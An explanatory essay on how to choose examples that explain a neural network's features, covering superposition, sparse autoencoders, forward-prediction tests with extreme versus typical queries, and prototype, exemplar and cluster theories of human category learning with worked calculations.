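# Real examples or idealized prototypes: how to show people what a model's concepts respond to

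## What it means to explain a model's concept with examples

Interpretability research tries to find out what goes on inside a trained neural network. A network turns its input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and ends with an output such as a label or the next word. Training determines how the network computes these numbers, so nobody knows in advance what any of them represents. A common way to find out is to collect inputs that make one of the numbers large and look at what they share. Someone who sees twenty such inputs, all pictures of dogs, will conclude that the number responds to dogs, but this conclusion depends heavily on which twenty inputs the researcher picked.

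### Features, neurons and sparse autoencoders

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature of a vision network as a scalar function of the input, which means that it turns each input into a single number, called the feature's activation. The simplest features are single neurons, the network's basic units. More generally, a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If $h$ is the list of neuron outputs and $w$ the list of weights, the activation is $w \cdot h$. Consider an invented feature whose activation is 9 for a photograph of a retriever on a lawn, 5 for a terrier on a kitchen floor and 0 for a cat on a carpet. These three activations suggest a "dog" feature, but the activation for a photograph of an empty lawn is 4.

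Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not. The neuron responds separately to whiskers and to shiny bonnets. In the same network, one layer has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

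The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Let two concepts share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each $f$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. A positive $h$ means that concept 1 is present, and a negative $h$ means that concept 2 is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present independently with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $2p^2$, against $p$ for a network that keeps concept 1 and drops concept 2. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and the difference is large for rare concepts. At $p = 0.01$, the error is 0.0002 instead of 0.01. *Toy Models of Superposition*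 (2022) reports a matching pattern in small trained networks, where neurons go from one meaning to several as the features become rarer. Superposition may not be the only cause. A network can also store two features along perpendicular directions that are at an angle to its neurons, so that every neuron responds to both. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model.

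A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites a model's internal activity $x$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first computes an activation for every feature $i$,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

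where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original activity as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$ and $b$ a constant. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalizes every active feature, so most activations end up at exactly zero. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (roughly a word). Its reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original activity. For 82% of the features checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE was not just recovering individual neurons.

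Nothing in that formula depends on meaning, however. Suppose dogs and lawns usually appear together and are represented by perpendicular directions of length 1. For a dog on a lawn, the penalty is 2 with two separate features but only $\sqrt{2}$ with one merged feature. Training can therefore favor the kind of dog-and-grass feature invented above.

Tidy examples are also weaker evidence than they look, because people are good at finding a theme in twenty pictures. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and co-workers, in which the strongest examples for random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. They also cite a 2026 finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

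### Where an example comes from and where it sits

The question whether to show "real examples or idealized prototypes" runs together two choices. One is the source of the example. A real example comes unchanged from a dataset, while somebody builds a synthesized one, by optimizing an image until the feature responds as strongly as possible, by editing a photograph, or by asking a generative model for it. The other choice is the example's position in the feature's range: at the extreme top, in the bulk of the inputs that activate it, close to the line between responding and not responding, or on the far side of that line. Any source can go with any position. For the dog-and-grass feature, with invented activations in brackets:

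| Position | Real example | Synthesized example |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Photograph of a retriever on a lawn (9) | Image optimized for the feature, crowded with snouts and blades of grass (14) |
| Typical | Photograph of a terrier on a kitchen floor (5) | Generated picture of an empty football pitch (4) |
| Boundary | Street scene with a thin strip of grass along the kerb (0.3) | The retriever photograph with the dog painted out and the lawn faded almost to bare earth (0.2) |
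| Non-responding | Photograph of a cat on a carpet (0) | The retriever photograph with a fox in place of the dog and sand in place of the lawn (0) |

In practice, researchers have mostly used examples that activate a unit or feature very strongly. Optimized images are made to do this, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, kept only those that activated a unit at least as strongly as its strongest photograph did. Researchers usually choose real examples this way too. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, illustrate each feature with texts from the 20 that activate it most strongly. Comparing optimized images with top photographs can therefore show the effect of an example's source, but not the effect of how strongly it activates the unit.

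Synthesized examples do not have to be extreme. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model reads 15 texts that activate a feature and writes similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Even when a feature looks easy to interpret, some of the new texts do not activate it, so how strongly a synthesized text activates a feature is unknown until somebody runs it through the model being studied.

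The two choices also address different concerns. Source matters because features often appear together in photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would show birds, and a viewer could not tell whether feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky activated it. An optimized image should in principle contain only what raises the activation, which is why Olah and colleagues credit it with establishing a causal link. They use dataset examples to see what the neuron does in practice, including whether it also responds to a second kind of input.

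Where an example falls in a feature's activation range matters because the feature can respond to different things at weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all the strongest activations of one feature were references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They suggest several possible reasons. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE might have separated its features badly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weaker activations.

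Researchers disagree about how much the lower range of activations matters. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little and hold that the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behavior. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's impact on the network's output is spread quite evenly across all inputs, and proposes describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". Both could be right, because the first claim is about SAE features and the second is about raw neurons. Relying on the top nine photographs is therefore riskier when explaining a neuron than when explaining an SAE feature.

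### Testing whether the examples worked

Examples can easily make people feel that they understand a feature, so the usual check is a forward-prediction test, in which someone who has seen the explanation predicts the feature's response to new inputs. The examples in the explanation are called reference examples, and the new inputs are called query examples. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) credit the general idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) and were the first to apply it to the intermediate layers of an image network. In the fullest version of the task in their paper, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then picks which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

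A model can also read the examples in place of a person. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra predicts which of two images activates an SAE feature more, for five pairs of images on each of 1,000 features. Tests of text features often first turn the examples into a written description. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed 40 short activating passages to one language model, which wrote a description. A second model got only the description and judged which new passages would activate the feature. A bad score can then come from the examples or the description.

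What any of these tests measures depends on the queries. For example, a feature might respond to dogs or grass, and most strongly to both together. Three people look at photographs of dogs on lawns to work out what it responds to. One concludes "dogs", another concludes "grass", and the third gets it right. Asked to choose between a new photograph of a retriever on a lawn and one of a cat on a carpet, all three answer correctly. If the retriever is replaced with an empty lawn, the person who concluded "dogs" has to guess, and if it is replaced with a terrier in a kitchen, the person who concluded "grass" does. A test made only of extreme queries like the first would give all three a perfect score, so the experimenter would report that the feature is easy to understand even though two of them had misunderstood it.

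Extreme queries also favor extreme references. Zimmermann and colleagues ranked images by activation, then used the top images as references and the next ones down as queries. A participant can then succeed by matching pictures that look alike, without knowing how the unit responds to other images. Typical references, such as the terrier in the kitchen, would score poorly on that test even if they taught people more about the feature as a whole.

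Borowski and colleagues considered a version of this complaint, that real reference images have an unfair advantage over optimized ones when the queries are also real and extreme. They answered that people want to know how units behave on natural inputs, so natural queries are the right ones. That is a good reason to use natural queries, but it doesn't justify using only extreme ones. They chose extreme queries to estimate the best performance people could reach, and they concede elsewhere in the paper that their result may not carry over to less extreme queries.

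In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues then tested two networks with less extreme queries, drawn from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations, while keeping the references unchanged. With real references, accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. With optimized references, it fell close to chance at the 99th percentile, the only harder level they tested for those images. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict at these less extreme levels.

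The harder test would be unfair if a unit's strongest responses had a different cause from its moderate ones, because extreme references could not then be expected to help. The distribution of activations had one smooth hump with no separate peak at the top, so the paper concludes that the queries belonged to the same regime as the references. This is only partial evidence, because responses with different causes can also form a single hump. For the invented feature, activations of around 5 for dogs indoors and around 4 for empty lawns would blur together in this way.

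The same problem occurs with text. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest passages did worse on weakly activating ones, and noted that scoring on the strongest passages alone would have hidden this. They scored descriptions on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating passages.

Choosing queries that the concept does not respond to takes as much thought. Almost any random photograph lacks both dogs and grass, so rejecting it proves very little, and a description as loose as "outdoor scenes and animals" would pass many such tests. A blog post from the research group EleutherAI describes randomly sampled counterexamples as a weak signal of an explanation's precision. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful design, in which the passages for explaining and testing come from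 separate sets of articles. The explanation draws on up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Besides random inactive passages, the test includes a harder set in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

Even a well-spread sample of real queries may not show which of two correlated concepts a model responds to. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* warns that a high-scoring explanation may do very poorly on text unlike the text it was tested on, because the explanation only describes a correlation. For example, if nearly every dog in a dataset stands on grass, "dogs" and "grass" will score almost equally well on real photographs, however many the experimenter uses.

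The queries have to match the purpose. Someone who wants to predict a feature's behavior in ordinary use should draw queries from ordinary inputs, in roughly their natural proportions. Extreme queries are fine for testing whether people can recognize what activates a feature most strongly. Someone who suspects that a label is wrong needs queries for which the label's prediction differs from the feature's actual response, even if such inputs are so rare that they have to be constructed.

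That last purpose concerns what may be called a misaligned concept, a feature whose responses don't match the human concept assigned to it. The invented feature would be misaligned if someone labeled it "dog", because it activates on an empty lawn.

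## How people represent categories: prototypes and stored exemplars

Someone who looks at twenty photographs and concludes that a feature responds to dogs has learned a category from examples. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for decades, often with invented categories so that they know exactly which examples each participant has seen. They disagree about what people remember. According to prototype theory, people average the examples into one summary and compare new items with it. According to exemplar theory, they remember the individual examples and compare new items with all of them.

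Prototype and exemplar theories help predict what a viewer will learn from a given set of images, but they don't settle which images to use when explaining a feature. Explanations needn't show exemplars just because people store exemplars, or a single idealized image just because people store prototypes.

### Prototypes and typicality

On the classical view, a concept has a definition, a set of features that all its members have and nothing else does, so every member is an equally good example. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, summarize the evidence against this view, much of it from Eleanor Rosch and co-workers in the 1970s. People judge some members to be better examples than others, and they are faster to confirm that a typical member belongs. A robin is a typical bird partly because it flies, but flying can't be part of the definition because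 penguins are birds and don't fly. Rosch and Mervis explained typicality by family resemblance, meaning that a typical member shares many features with the rest of its category and few with other categories.

These findings describe people's judgments but don't show what people store. The case for a stored prototype rests more on experiments with dot patterns, which Posner and Keele popularized in 1968. The experimenter scatters nine dots at random to make a prototype, then shifts the dots to make distorted versions. Participants learn to sort the distortions of several prototypes without seeing the prototypes.

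Medin and Schaffer describe two results from such experiments. People classified the unseen prototype almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had trained on, and better than other new patterns. When tested several days later, they had forgotten much more about the training patterns than about the prototype. The natural explanation is that people had formed an average and remembered it longer than the individual patterns.

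To state the theory exactly, treat each item as a point whose coordinates are its values on dimensions such as size and color. Let $P_J$ be the average of the training examples in category $J$, and let $s$ measure the similarity of two points. The probability that someone puts item $i$ in category $J$ is then

$$P(J \mid i) = \frac{s(i, P_J)}{\sum_K s(i, P_K)},$$

where $K$ runs over all the categories. Each category contributes a single comparison. Once a person has the average, the individual examples have no further effect.

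### Stored exemplars

Medin and Schaffer proposed in their context theory that people classify a new item by retrieving similar examples and their categories from memory, with the item itself as the cue, rather than by using any such average. These memories can be incomplete, since someone who suspects that only color matters may store very little about shape.

In this theory, the similarity between two items is the product of their similarities on each dimension, which range from 0 to 1. The similarity of a yellow circle to a blue triangle, for example, is their similarity in color times their similarity in shape. A single large difference can therefore outweigh any number of resemblances. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which looks like a person in many ways, though people don't take it for one.

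Multiplication also makes one close match worth more than two moderate ones. Suppose every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.12. An item with one mismatch to one stored example and three to another has a total similarity of $0.12 + 0.12^3 = 0.122$. An item with two mismatches to each has $2 \times 0.12^2 = 0.029$. Counting only matching features would give the two items the same score, because each has four mismatches in total.

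Medin and Schaffer designed their first experiment to test this difference. The items had four two-valued dimensions, coded 1 or 0, with 1111 at the center of category A and 0000 at the center of category B. Each new test item was one mismatch from the center of its own category, so a prototype rule predicts the same accuracy for both categories. But a new A item such as 0111 was one mismatch from two of the A items in training, while a new B item such as 1000 was one mismatch from only one B item and also one mismatch from an A item. Participants did better on the new A items, as the context theory predicts.

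Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), applied a more general version of the theory to experiments that other researchers had held against it. In this version, the generalized context model, the distance between items $i$ and $j$ and their similarity are

$$d_{ij} = \Big(\sum_m w_m\, |x_{im} - x_{jm}|^r\Big)^{1/r}, \qquad s_{ij} = e^{-c\, d_{ij}}.$$

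Here $x_{im}$ is the position of item $i$ on dimension $m$, and the weight $w_m$ is the share of attention that the dimension gets. For dimensions that people easily tell apart, such as shape and color, $r = 1$, which simply adds up the differences. For dimensions that they perceive as a whole, $r = 2$, which gives straight-line distance. The sensitivity $c$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The probability of choosing category $J$ is its share of the total summed similarity:

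$$P(J \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} N_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_K \sum_{k \in K} N_k\, s_{ik}},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of times example $j$ appeared in training. With $r = 1$, the exponential turns a sum of differences into a product of similarities, which gives Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule.

A prototype model averages the examples and then measures one similarity, while an exemplar model measures the similarity to each example and then adds the results. The order matters because similarity falls off so steeply. *SUSTAIN* (Love, Medin and Gureckis, 2004) gives the example of spoons, which tend to be either small and steel or large and wooden. The average spoon is halfway between these on both dimensions, so a small wooden spoon is as close to it as a small steel one. If someone instead stores one spoon of each kind, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.12, the small steel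 spoon has a summed similarity of $1 + 0.0144 = 1.014$, and the small wooden one has only $0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24$. Storing the examples preserves the link between size and material, which averaging loses.

### The Hayes-Roth experiment in numbers

If people only remember individual examples, it seems odd that they do so well on a prototype they have never seen. We can check this by hand using an experiment reported in *Concept learning and the recognition and classification of exemplars* (Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, 1977).

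Participants learned to sort descriptions of people into two clubs. Each description gave an age, an education and a marital status, each with four possible values, coded 1 to 4. People with more 1s than 2s belonged to Club 1, and those with more 2s than 1s belonged to Club 2. When the numbers of 1s and 2s were equal, the feedback named each club half the time. The value 3 had no effect, and anyone with a 4 belonged to neither club. The prototypes are therefore 111 and 222, and neither appeared in training. Some descriptions, such as 112, appeared ten times each, and others, such as 113, only once.

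Participants then rated each description from −5 (certainly Club 1) to +5 (certainly Club 2). The unseen 111 scored −2.82, and the three frequent Club 1 descriptions scored between −2.43 and −2.46. For Club 2, 222 scored 2.39, and its frequent neighbors scored between 2.12 and 2.32. The differences are small, but both prototypes got more extreme ratings than their neighbors. Participants also rated how sure they were that they had seen each description before. 112, 121 and 211 scored between 3.09 and 3.85, while 111 scored 0.49. Anderson, Kline and Beasley argued in 1979 that people must have learned both the individual descriptions and something more abstract.

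Nosofsky showed that memory for the individual descriptions is enough. The model has one free parameter, the distance that each mismatch adds, and a computer search set it to 2.12. Each mismatch then multiplies similarity by $e^{-2.12}$, or about 0.12. To find the summed similarity for 111, count the training presentations at each number of mismatches. In Club 1, 112, 121 and 211 are one mismatch away and appeared ten times each, and 113, 131 and 311 are also one mismatch away and appeared once each, which makes 33. The same count for the rest, with the ambiguous descriptions split evenly between the clubs, gives:

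| Mismatches | Similarity | Club 1, from 111 | Club 2, from 111 | Club 1, from 112 | Club 2, from 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 33 | 0 | 6 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.0144 | 18 | 45 | 29 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.0017 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Summed similarity | | 4.22 | 0.66 | 11.15 | 3.15 |

For the prototype, 111, the Club 1 sum is $33 \times 0.12 + 18 \times 0.0144 = 4.22$, so the predicted probability of choosing Club 1 is $4.22 / (4.22 + 0.66) = 0.865$. For the frequent description, 112, it is $11.15 / (11.15 + 3.15) = 0.780$. The frequent description has far more total similarity to Club 1 because it matches its own ten presentations exactly, but it is also one mismatch away from 212 and 122, which are frequent members of Club 2. The prototype has no close neighbors in Club 2, so a larger share of its total similarity is to Club 1.

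Nosofsky assumes that people base recognition on total familiarity, which is an item's summed similarity to everything they saw in training. Adding similarity to the people who belonged to neither club gives totals of 5.47 for 111 and 14.89 for 112, which reverses their order. Over all 28 test items, the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the ratings was 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition.

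A prototype rule also predicts that 111 and 222 get the most extreme classifications. But if people had stored only the prototypes, 111 should have seemed the most familiar description in Club 1, and it did not. The evidence is weaker for Club 2, where recognition ratings averaged 1.66 for the frequent descriptions and 1.50 for 222. The data also don't rule out that people store both examples and an average. The Hayes-Roths proposed instead that people store an example's properties and combinations of those properties. The exemplar model's advantage is its simplicity, although its single parameter was fitted to the same ratings. The model is also wrong about 444, which it predicts should seem slightly less familiar than 333 but which people found much more familiar.

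A prototype might survive a delay because many memories support it, so losing a few has little effect. In the same example, if someone forgets all ten presentations of 112, its Club 1 sum drops from 11.15 to 1.15, and the probability of placing it in Club 1 falls from 0.78 to 0.27. The sum for the prototype, 111, loses only 1.2 of its 4.22, and the probability stays at 0.82.

Nosofsky found a similar result in dot-pattern data that Omohundro collected in 1981. A week after training, participants had to pick which of three patterns they had seen before. The two wrong answers were equally distant from the right one, but one was shifted toward the prototype and the other away from it. For categories of twelve patterns, participants chose the old pattern 43% of the time, the one nearer the prototype 39% and the other 18%. Simulations of the exemplar model gave 45%, 38% and 16%. Patterns near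 the prototype resemble many training patterns, so they feel familiar even without a stored prototype.

The theory also distinguishes being a good example from being a clear member. In a 1982 experiment by Bourne, shapes with exactly one of two critical values always belonged to the concept, while shapes with both values belonged only some of the time. When shapes with both values belonged 75% of the time, participants picked them as the better example in 71% of comparisons. Yet by the end of training, participants classified these shapes as members only 79% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for shapes with one value. Nosofsky explains this by proposing that typicality depends on summed similarity to the concept's members, whereas classification also depends on similarity to everything outside the concept. If this holds for features too, a viewer may pick out an excellent example of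 a feature and still be wrong about which inputs activate it.

### The dispute over small categories

Many of the experiments behind exemplar theory used categories that are unusually easy to memorize. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, object that these categories typically had about four items each and were hard to tell apart, and that researchers fitted their models only after long training. Someone who sees the same eight items dozens of times may learn which label goes with which item without any sense of a category. Averaging results across many participants also put prototype models at a disadvantage.

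Smith and Minda therefore tracked individual learners from the start. In their first experiment, 32 students sorted made-up six-letter words such as "gafuzi" and "wysero" into two groups of seven, over 392 trials with feedback. In half the category structures, every word shared most of its letters with its own group's prototype. In the other half, each group also had an exception, a word that shared five of its six letters with the other group's prototype. A learner who relies only on the prototypes will always misclassify the exception, so getting it right requires memorizing it.

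In Smith and Minda's four experiments, the exemplar model fitted better when the categories were small and poorly separated, even early in learning. When they were larger and better separated, the prototype model had a strong early advantage, which it lost slowly. Smith and Minda conclude that people tend to begin with prototypes and rely more on memorized examples with practice.

Nosofsky has published several replies since 2000. His main defense is that stored exemplars can produce all of this if similarity changes during learning. People may come to attend to different dimensions, and their sensitivity $c$ may rise. When $c$ is small, the curve that relates similarity to distance is almost a straight line, so averaging before or after measuring similarity gives nearly the same result. For items with two-valued dimensions, the distance to the average is exactly the average distance to the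 examples. A learner who stores every word but barely tells them apart would therefore look like someone using a prototype. As sensitivity rises, exact matches count for more, and the learner can learn the exceptions.

Nosofsky's model can also raise each category's summed similarity to a power $\gamma$ before computing the probability, which makes choices more decisive. With $\gamma = 2$, the probability for 111 in the Hayes-Roth example rises from 0.865 to 0.976, though what the person remembers stays the same. The exemplar model that Smith and Minda tested had no such exponent, so some of its failures could come from the choice rule. Nosofsky concedes that some of these adjustments were made after the fact, and claims only that a single exemplar-based system may be enough. This is a fair answer to the claim that the data require prototypes, but a theory with adjustable sensitivity, attention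 and choice rule is hard to refute.

Dot patterns provide a more specific test. The distortions that people study surround the prototype at a distance, so the prototype is not much closer to them than another new distortion would be. *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* argues that if people compare new patterns with stored distortions, the prototype should have only a small advantage and performance should fall gently with distance from it, whereas comparing them with the prototype should produce a steep fall. The paper uses steep falls as evidence for prototypes. In one of Nosofsky's own reanalyses, an exemplar model also underpredicted how often people recognized the prototype. Participants in an experiment by Metcalfe and Fisher called the unseen prototype "old" 73% of the time, while the best-fitting exemplar model predicted 66%.

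Nobody observes the stored representation directly, which is part of the difficulty. Wills's *Models of Categorization* lists it as one component of a model, along with how people perceive the items, what they attend to, how they weigh the evidence and how they turn that evidence into a choice. A change in one component can make up for a change in another, so one model can fit the same choices better than another and still have the wrong kind of memory.

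### Both kinds of signal in the brain

Brain imaging can avoid some of these problems. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, scanned people while they learned two species of cartoon animal that varied in eight two-valued features. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype in exactly two features, and the prototypes appeared only in tests. For each test animal, the researchers computed its similarity to the prototypes and its similarity to the training animals. They looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with either measure. The two similarities can differ sharply even when both models predict the same choice. For example, a prototype matches itself perfectly but is not especially close to any training animal.

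During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus followed similarity to the prototypes. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex followed similarity to the training animals. Two earlier studies had identified the same regions, but one found only prototype signals and the other only exemplar signals. The behavioral evidence was also mixed. Participants were more accurate on animals closer to the prototype, but they were also more accurate on training animals than on new ones at the same distance (83% versus 77%).

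In the final test, only the prototype signals remained, and the advantage for training animals was no longer statistically significant. The prototype model was the best fit for 66% of participants. This shift toward prototypes is the opposite of the one Smith and Minda describe, but Bowman and colleagues had deliberately chosen training animals close to the prototypes, which encourages people to average. The analysis covered only 29 people, and during learning, activity in the prototype regions did not track prototypes significantly more closely than it tracked exemplars. The study is good evidence that people can hold both kinds of information about one category, but much weaker evidence about which kind they come to rely on.

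### Clusters

A third possibility is that people store something between one average and every example. In SUSTAIN, Love and colleagues' model, the learner begins with a single cluster and adds another only when something surprising happens. A learner with one cluster for small birds and another for four-legged mammals will classify a bat as a bird, because the bat is small and flies. When told that the bat is a mammal, the learner creates a new cluster for it, and the next bat goes there. New clusters can grow into prototypes. A category behaves much like a prototype when it has one cluster and much like a set of exemplars when every example has its own.

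Clusters suit polysemantic neurons better than a single average does. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. These have no sensible average, but a viewer could learn a cluster for each. If SUSTAIN is right, a viewer who has learned the cat cluster will add one for cars only after seeing a car front, expecting no response and finding that there is one. A viewer whose reference images all show cats has no reason to add a second cluster. In SUSTAIN, the clusters also depend on the order of the examples and on the task. People who predict an item's category from its features can form different clusters from people who predict a missing feature from the category, even when both groups see the same information.

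### From memory to reference images

Even if exemplar theory were entirely correct, it would not imply that explanations should show real examples. In psychology, an "exemplar" is a remembered individual, whether real or artificial. The dot patterns, made-up words and cartoon animals in these experiments are all artificial, and someone who stores exemplars would store an optimized image as readily as a photograph. Prototype theory doesn't rule out real examples either, because people still need examples to average into a prototype, and those can be real.

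The theories have implications for which positions in a feature's range to show. For the invented feature that responds to dogs or grass, we describe each image only by whether it contains a dog and whether it contains grass. A viewer sees nine reference images that activate the feature and nine images of cats on carpets that do not. Using 0.12 per mismatch and equal attention to dogs and grass, the formulas above give the probability that the viewer expects the feature to respond to an empty lawn or to a dog indoors. Both activate the feature, so a higher probability is better.

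| Nine activating references | Empty lawn: exemplars | Empty lawn: prototype | Dog indoors: exemplars | Dog indoors: prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 dogs on lawns | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 dogs on lawns, 3 empty lawns | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 dogs on lawns, 3 empty lawns, 3 dogs indoors | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

A learner who stores exemplars and one who averages them would both have to guess the concept from nine dogs on lawns, the strongest examples. Adding only empty lawns would push both toward "grass". The mixed set works well for the learner who stores exemplars but not for the one who averages, because the average of a lawn without a dog and a dog without a lawn lies halfway between responding and not responding. The averaging learner would need to see dogs and lawns as two separate groups, each with its own average. How people store examples can therefore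 affect how researchers should arrange them. The calculation is the same for photographs and synthesized images.

These numbers are only illustrations, and equal attention is the least realistic assumption behind them. Category-learning models mostly describe how people sort abstract shapes, where, as Wills notes, prior knowledge is unlikely to matter much. But people looking at photographs already have a concept of dogs, so in the model's terms they give the dog dimension most of the weight before seeing any examples. After seeing nine dogs on lawns, they would therefore be confident of the wrong answer.

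The conditions for learning also differ. In Borowski and colleagues' image test, the reference images stay in view, so participants don't need to remember them. Laboratory learners may go through hundreds of trials with feedback, and the case for exemplars is strongest at the end of this training. Someone who glances at nine images is closer to the start of training, where Smith and Minda found that prototype models often fit the data better.

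Nosofsky's own recent work treats the choice of which examples to show as a separate problem from whether people store exemplars. It applies the exemplar model to natural categories, such as types of rock, and uses it to search for better ways of teaching them.

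## Typical, average, ideal and extreme examples

In most laboratory experiments on categories, the average member is also the best example because the experimenters built the category around it. Posner and Keele's dot patterns, for instance, are all distortions of one central pattern. In other categories, including the features inside a model, the average member, the most common kind of member, the member closest to an ideal and the most extreme member can all be different. People still call each of them a "good" or "typical" example.

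Suppose that 1,000 photographs in a dataset activate the invented feature that responds to dogs or grass. Of these, 600 show empty lawns (activation 4), 300 show dogs indoors (5) and 100 show dogs on lawns (9).

| Meaning of "good example" | Photograph | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent kind | An empty lawn | 4 |
| Average member | None: the average is 70% lawn and 40% dog | 4.8, which no photograph has |
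| Closest to an ideal | A clear portrait of a dog indoors, for someone who thinks the feature means "dog" | 5 |
| Most extreme | A dog on a lawn | 9 |

A researcher who picks the nine strongest photographs will show nine dogs on lawns, the rarest kind in the set.

### Family resemblance

In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis provide much of the evidence that typical members of a category are average ones. They gave 400 students the names of everyday things, such as "car" or "sled", and 90 seconds to list the attributes of each. The names covered 20 items in each of six categories, including vehicles, fruit and furniture. An attribute earned one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's score was the sum of its attributes' points. A car scores well because many other vehicles also have wheels, an engine and seats.

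Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The rank correlation between these ratings and the scores was between 0.84 and 0.94 in all six categories. When the researchers used pictures of individual objects instead of names, the correlation ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars.

These scores measure how much an item has in common with the other kinds in its category, not how often people come across it. "Car" and "blimp" each count once, however many cars are on the road. Frequency does affect a dataset search for a feature's typical inputs, because common kinds of input turn up more often.

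Rosch and Mervis also found that almost no attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero. Students who heard about these results often insisted that all the members must share something, even when they couldn't say what. The paper's explanation is that people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and those examples do have a lot in common.

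A grid of top-activating photographs could create the same illusion. Nine photographs of dogs on lawns all show fur, four legs, grass and daylight, and a viewer could easily think the feature requires any of these. The 900 weaker photographs would show that it requires none of them, since the lawns have no fur or legs and the indoor pictures have no grass or daylight.

### Ideals

The best example of a diet food has few calories, rather than an average number. In experiments that Lawrence Barsalou published in 1985, people judged members of categories with a purpose, such as clothes to wear in the snow, by how well they served that purpose. Similarity to other members had no effect in these categories, although it was the strongest influence in ordinary ones such as birds. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, give the down jacket as the best example of snow clothing because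 it is the warmest, not because it resembles the rest.

An ideal can be rare or not exist at all. *Ad Hoc Categories*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that few foods people eat on a diet have zero calories, but that this ideal still determines which of them seem typical. An optimized image can be a similar ideal for a feature. It may activate the feature more strongly than any photograph does, so it can be an excellent example of what raises the activation even if it resembles nothing in the dataset.

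Lynch and colleagues tested whether ideals could also organize an ordinary category. They asked 24 people who worked with trees around Chicago, and 20 students, to rate 48 species on how good an example of a tree each was. They measured how average a species was with an earlier task, in which experts sorted cards with the species' names into groups. A species counted as average if it was close to many others in those groupings. The experts had also labeled some groups "weed trees", meaning species that are messy, weak or hard to get rid of.

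The experts' best examples were tall and seldom weedy. With the other predictors held constant, their ratings had a correlation of −0.59 with weediness and 0.54 with height. Being central also mattered, but less, with a correlation of 0.35. The paper mistakenly describes these correlations as percentages of variance. Squaring them gives about 35%, 29% and 12% of the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained. How often a species appeared in street-tree surveys had no reliable effect.

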